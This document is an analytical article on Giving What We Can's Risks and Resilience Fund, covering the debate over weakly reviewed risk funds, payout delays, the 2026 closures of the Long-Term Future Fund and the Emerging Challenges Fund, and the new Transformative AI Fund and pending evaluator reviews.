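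Townsend, who had left Giving What We Can by then, replied that the option with the highest expected impact under a donor's own worldview was not always the most thoroughly vetted one. He said someone who took the risk from AI very seriously would probably still want to give to the two risk funds, even if their work was less rigorous than GiveWell's. He also noted that the charity had disclosed the problem. On its page about how it evaluates evaluators, Giving What We Can does warn that the quality of its recommendations varies with the state of charity evaluation in each area, but its example is animal welfare, and it says nothing specific there about catastrophic risks.

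Huw suggested a small label beside the riskier options on the website, linking to an explanation. Donors could then see how strong the evidence was as well as whether a fund had passed. Townsend saw no easy solution and worried that a warning might make a fund look worse than it was. Another participant, Elliot, added that a funder who accepts a high rate of failure should still estimate the odds of success and how much good a success would do.

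Another commenter worried that some cause areas would become more rigorous while others were left behind. The research team replied that its reviews raised standards in all of them, because it told evaluators what to improve, and an evaluator that failed to improve was more likely to lose its recommendation if a rival did. Animal welfare provides some evidence for this. Animal Charity Evaluators changed its grant programme after the 2023 criticism, and in 2024 it won a recommendation and half of the animal fund's money. But this pressure requires repeat reviews, and neither risk fund had received one.

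Both sides accepted that the evidence for the risk funds was weaker. When Huw asked where they disagreed, Townsend guessed that it was about how visitors to the website understood a recommendation and whether the charity could realistically make the difference clearer. A survey of donors could help to answer the first question.

Townsend's appeal to worldviews also answers only part of the objection. It explains why someone worried about AI might choose a poorly tested risk fund over a well-tested health charity, but it doesn't help that person decide whether to trust the fund or give directly to an established organisation in the same field. The strength of the review matters for that choice whatever the donor's worldview, and a label would have been useful.

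## Whether the fund added anything to giving directly

When Giving What We Can announced its cause-area funds, two forum users doubted that anyone needed them. MHR asked under the launch post why EA Funds' existing funds were not enough, and expected a second set within Effective Ventures to add overhead and confusion. The one possible benefit MHR saw was that Giving What We Can could stop recommending an EA Funds programme if it found problems there, but EA Funds could also respond by fixing them.

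Andrew, the other user, gave global health as an example. Effective Ventures already had a health fund managed by GiveWell's staff, and its new one also deferred to GiveWell. Andrew thought the new fund would only become fully useful if Giving What We Can found another health evaluator it endorsed, or developed substantial expertise itself.

Hoeijmakers replied that the new funds would eventually draw on nearly all evaluators, and described a plan to use Founders Pledge's research as well as Longview's. MHR accepted that the funds might be useful given how Effective Ventures was organised, but would have preferred to change EA Funds, for example by letting its managers make grants that nobody had applied for.

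The objection was weaker for the Risks and Resilience Fund than for the health fund, because half of its money went to the Emerging Challenges Fund, which EA Funds did not offer. But donors could give equal amounts directly to both recipients on the same platform. The fund would save them only that small effort unless Giving What We Can later changed the recipients or their shares.

### How the fund divided its money

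Giving What We Can does not seem to have changed its choice of funds or the equal split between them. It divided the first two rounds equally and planned to do the same with later ones, and it was still relying on only these two funds when both announced their closure in 2026. A donor who had instead set up equal monthly donations directly to each in November 2023 would have supported the same two funds, and in the same proportions if the plan held.

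The money probably mattered more to the Emerging Challenges Fund than to the Long-Term Future Fund. Each received about $160,000 from the first two rounds, at rough exchange rates. That was between 4% and 5% of the roughly $3.5 million that Longview Philanthropy says the Emerging Challenges Fund had granted since 2022. It was less than 1% of the just under $35 million that EA Funds reports the Long-Term Future Fund had granted since 2017.

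The fund may still have helped by attracting donors who would otherwise have given nothing to this cause. There are no published figures on how many of its donors would have given to the two recipients anyway.

Some of the payments were late. Effective Ventures was winding down, so its projects had to find new legal homes. Giving What We Can (2024) announced on 31 August that it had completed its separation. This work had delayed the fund's third round, which was to combine donations from April to September. Giving What We Can expected to pay out that round in the last quarter of 2024 or the first quarter of 2025, so someone who gave in early April would wait about six months or more.

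EA Funds chose to leave Effective Ventures as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the effective altruism community. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar set a target date of 1 July 2025 and announced a two-month pause in processing new grants. They wrote that nothing would change for people donating through Giving What We Can. However, applicants whose grants fell within the pause would not be paid until after 1 August, so donations could take longer to reach projects. The separation also took longer than planned. *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's progress report from February 2026, says that CEA was still part of Effective Ventures.

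These delays are a weak argument for giving directly. A donor who chose the Long-Term Future Fund on Giving What We Can's platform would have relied on the same two organisations to move the money, and would probably have had to wait too.

### Why the recipients never changed

Hoeijmakers' reply depended on new reviews, and the research team did not carry out any in this cause area in 2024 or 2025.

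The team completed three reviews in 2024, one of Founders Pledge's health fund and two of programmes run by Animal Charity Evaluators. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* explains that, when choosing which evaluators to review, the team considered how much its donors were giving to each one and how likely the team was to reach a justifiable conclusion in the time available. The second consideration may have counted against funds for catastrophic risks, which are especially hard to assess, but the team did not give this as a reason. It noted that it had not reviewed any evaluators in that area in 2024, so it would keep relying on the two funds from 2023.

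In 2025 the team spent about twice as long on each evaluator as before, roughly 20 researcher-days according to Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. It completed two global health reviews, a second one of GiveWell and one of the Happier Lives Institute, which the team decided not to rely on yet. In its forum post on the results, Giving What We Can listed new reviews of both risk funds among its next priorities because it had last reviewed them in 2023. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) still listed 2023 reports for both funds and mentioned plans for reviews in the area that year.

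Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund was the obvious candidate for a third recipient. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* explains that the charity used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge managed it, but stopped when it limited its recommendations to those from evaluators it had reviewed and chosen to rely on. The fund's grantees include SecureBio, which the Longtermism Fund had also supported, and a Johns Hopkins project to get better protective equipment into the US emergency stockpile. Townsend had hoped to look at the fund in 2024. By late 2026 the team still had not assessed it, so its absence from the recommendations did not reflect a judgment of its quality.

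The animal fund shows that the design could work as Hoeijmakers described. After the 2024 reviews, the team moved The Humane League's half of the money to Animal Charity Evaluators' grant programme. Donors with a monthly payment to the animal fund did not have to act, while those who had copied the original split themselves would have had to notice the change and update their donations. Giving What We Can says it reviews the animal fund's allocation at least once a year.

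The team's reason for dropping The Humane League also bears on the risk funds. It had no new criticism of the charity's work, but its evidence was out of date and it did not expect to investigate again. Giving What We Can said it expected a grantmaker's approach to change more slowly than a single charity's programmes. On that view, an old review of the Long-Term Future Fund could still be useful when an equally old review of a charity was not. But this depends on the grantmaker keeping its staff and methods. When Caleb and his colleagues announced the merger in 2025, they said they would consider renaming any fund whose staff or operations changed significantly, and added in a footnote that this was most likely to affect the Long-Term Future Fund.

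### Why both recipients closed

EA Funds announced in August 2026 that the Long-Term Future Fund would close because its managers were stepping back. Caleb Parikh, who had led the fund, gave his own reasons in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund started in 2017, few others made grants for AI safety. By 2026 several other funders had large programmes for the kinds of grant the fund specialised in, and new funders were asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

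Parikh wanted the field to get better at noticing important considerations that others underrated, and did not think more hours of grant evaluation were what it needed most. He doubted that full-time grantmakers developed this skill, because they spent little time building organisations or doing technical work. The fund had therefore relied largely on people who did such work and assessed grants on the side. But he acknowledged that grantmaking within CEA benefited greatly from dedicated staff, particularly for large numbers of small grants. The managers also had other projects they considered more valuable. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing donations.

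Another reason was that many of the grants Parikh was most excited about posed legal risks or risks to CEA's reputation, because they were to individuals or companies, or for work close to politics. He found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit CEA. He thought this tradeoff was reasonable for CEA, but he didn't want to make it himself.

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund at the same time, with a full-time team and a similar purpose. It could have kept the name Long-Term Future Fund, but Parikh thought that fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. If he is right, a review of such a fund loses much of its value when those people leave. This weakens the case for relying on a 2023 review for three years, since nobody had checked since then whether the people or their way of working had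 changed.

Longview Philanthropy said it closed the Emerging Challenges Fund because running a public fund across several causes took sustained time and attention, which it preferred to spend on advising major donors.

Neither organisation mentioned the quality of its grants as a reason for closing, and Giving What We Can had not withdrawn either recommendation beforehand. Giving What We Can had promised that the fund would move donors' money when its research team changed its mind about an evaluator. Instead, both evaluators closed before the team had reassessed them, and it had no reviewed replacement.

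### What happens to donations made before October 2026

Giving What We Can kept the two closing funds as recipients of donations received before October because it believed both could still spend the money well in their final rounds, planned for late 2026.

Some of the money for the Long-Term Future Fund might end up with the Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can has not evaluated. EA Funds planned to give roughly $2.8 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining balance of about $3.7 million to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, with the old managers making the final decisions. The other $0.9 million was a grant to start the Transformative AI Fund.

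Some money from the Risks and Resilience Fund has probably already gone to the Transformative AI Fund, because the balance that EA Funds divided included whatever the Long-Term Future Fund had not yet spent from earlier payments. Giving What We Can normally pays out donations from July to September in the following quarter, so that money would arrive after EA Funds had announced the division. EA Funds does not say how it will treat later money. If it applied the same proportions, $12.50 of a $100 donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund would reach the Transformative AI Fund. If the starting grant was a fixed sum, none of the later money would need to go there.

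Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* says its 2023 conclusion about the old fund does not apply to the new one, which has different managers and a slightly different remit. It still calls the starting grant a positive signal, since the old managers could have spent that money on other projects. That is fair, but the signal is not independent, because both funds belong to CEA and Parikh advises the new one. The grant is also in some tension with the promise Caleb and colleagues made at the merger that donations to one fund could not be reallocated to another. EA Funds might answer that this was an ordinary grant within the old fund's purpose, but for a donor the result is much the same as a reallocation.

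Much of the other $2.8 million was to go through Habryka's Lightcone Commons, which expected to handle about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Habryka, Parikh and possibly other staff of the old fund planned to take part, so people from the team Giving What We Can had recommended would still influence where the money went.

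Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the closure post welcomed this but thought conflicts of interest in choosing grant recipients were more important. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

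### What happens to donations from October onwards

Donations received from October depend on reviews that Giving What We Can had not finished. It had wanted to complete several in 2026, but of the eight potential evaluators it approached, only the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which Longview also runs, was available and ready.

Giving What We Can aimed to have the results by December, but no review seems to have been published by 5 December 2026. Its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page still described the fund as unevaluated in September. If the review is favourable, the Risks and Resilience Fund will probably give the nuclear fund only part of the money from the last quarter of 2026, because nuclear policy is only one way to reduce catastrophic risks. The rest will be held until a larger set of reviews in early 2027, and Giving What We Can expects to return to quarterly payments from the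 second quarter. Most of a donation made in October 2026 could therefore go unspent for six months or more.

Waiting is a drawback, especially for donors who believe that AI safety is urgent. EA Funds explains its own launch by citing Nan Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows large enough in time to make good use of new money. Someone who accepts this may not want to wait half a year. Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Founders Pledge's fund as options for donors who want their money allocated sooner, but it does not recommend any of them yet. It still calls the Risks and Resilience Fund the best public option for people who want their giving to follow the latest research, though most of that research did not exist yet that autumn.

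EA Funds has agreed to a review of the Transformative AI Fund in 2027. The fund has promised faster and more reliable responses to applicants and a public report every quarter, which would address two of the main weaknesses the reviewers found in its predecessor. But it only opened in August 2026, so the review team will have a few months of grants to judge and almost no results.

Its scope is also narrower, since for now it will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where these overlap with AI. If Giving What We Can relied only on this fund and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, its donors would support little work on pandemics, which received a third of the money in the Longtermism Fund's first two rounds. Founders Pledge's fund does support such work, so reviewing it would be more useful now than in 2023. Giving What We Can has not said whether the Founders Pledge fund will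 be among those reviewed in early 2027.

The team may also find no evaluator it can rely on. It asks whether an evaluator is among the most cost-effective places to give in its area, and Giving What We Can acknowledges "that answer can be no". If the team then chose recipients itself, donors could not easily reproduce its choices by giving to other public funds. But it would have to keep its knowledge of each recipient up to date, and in 2024 it stopped recommending The Humane League partly because it did not expect to keep its knowledge of that charity current.
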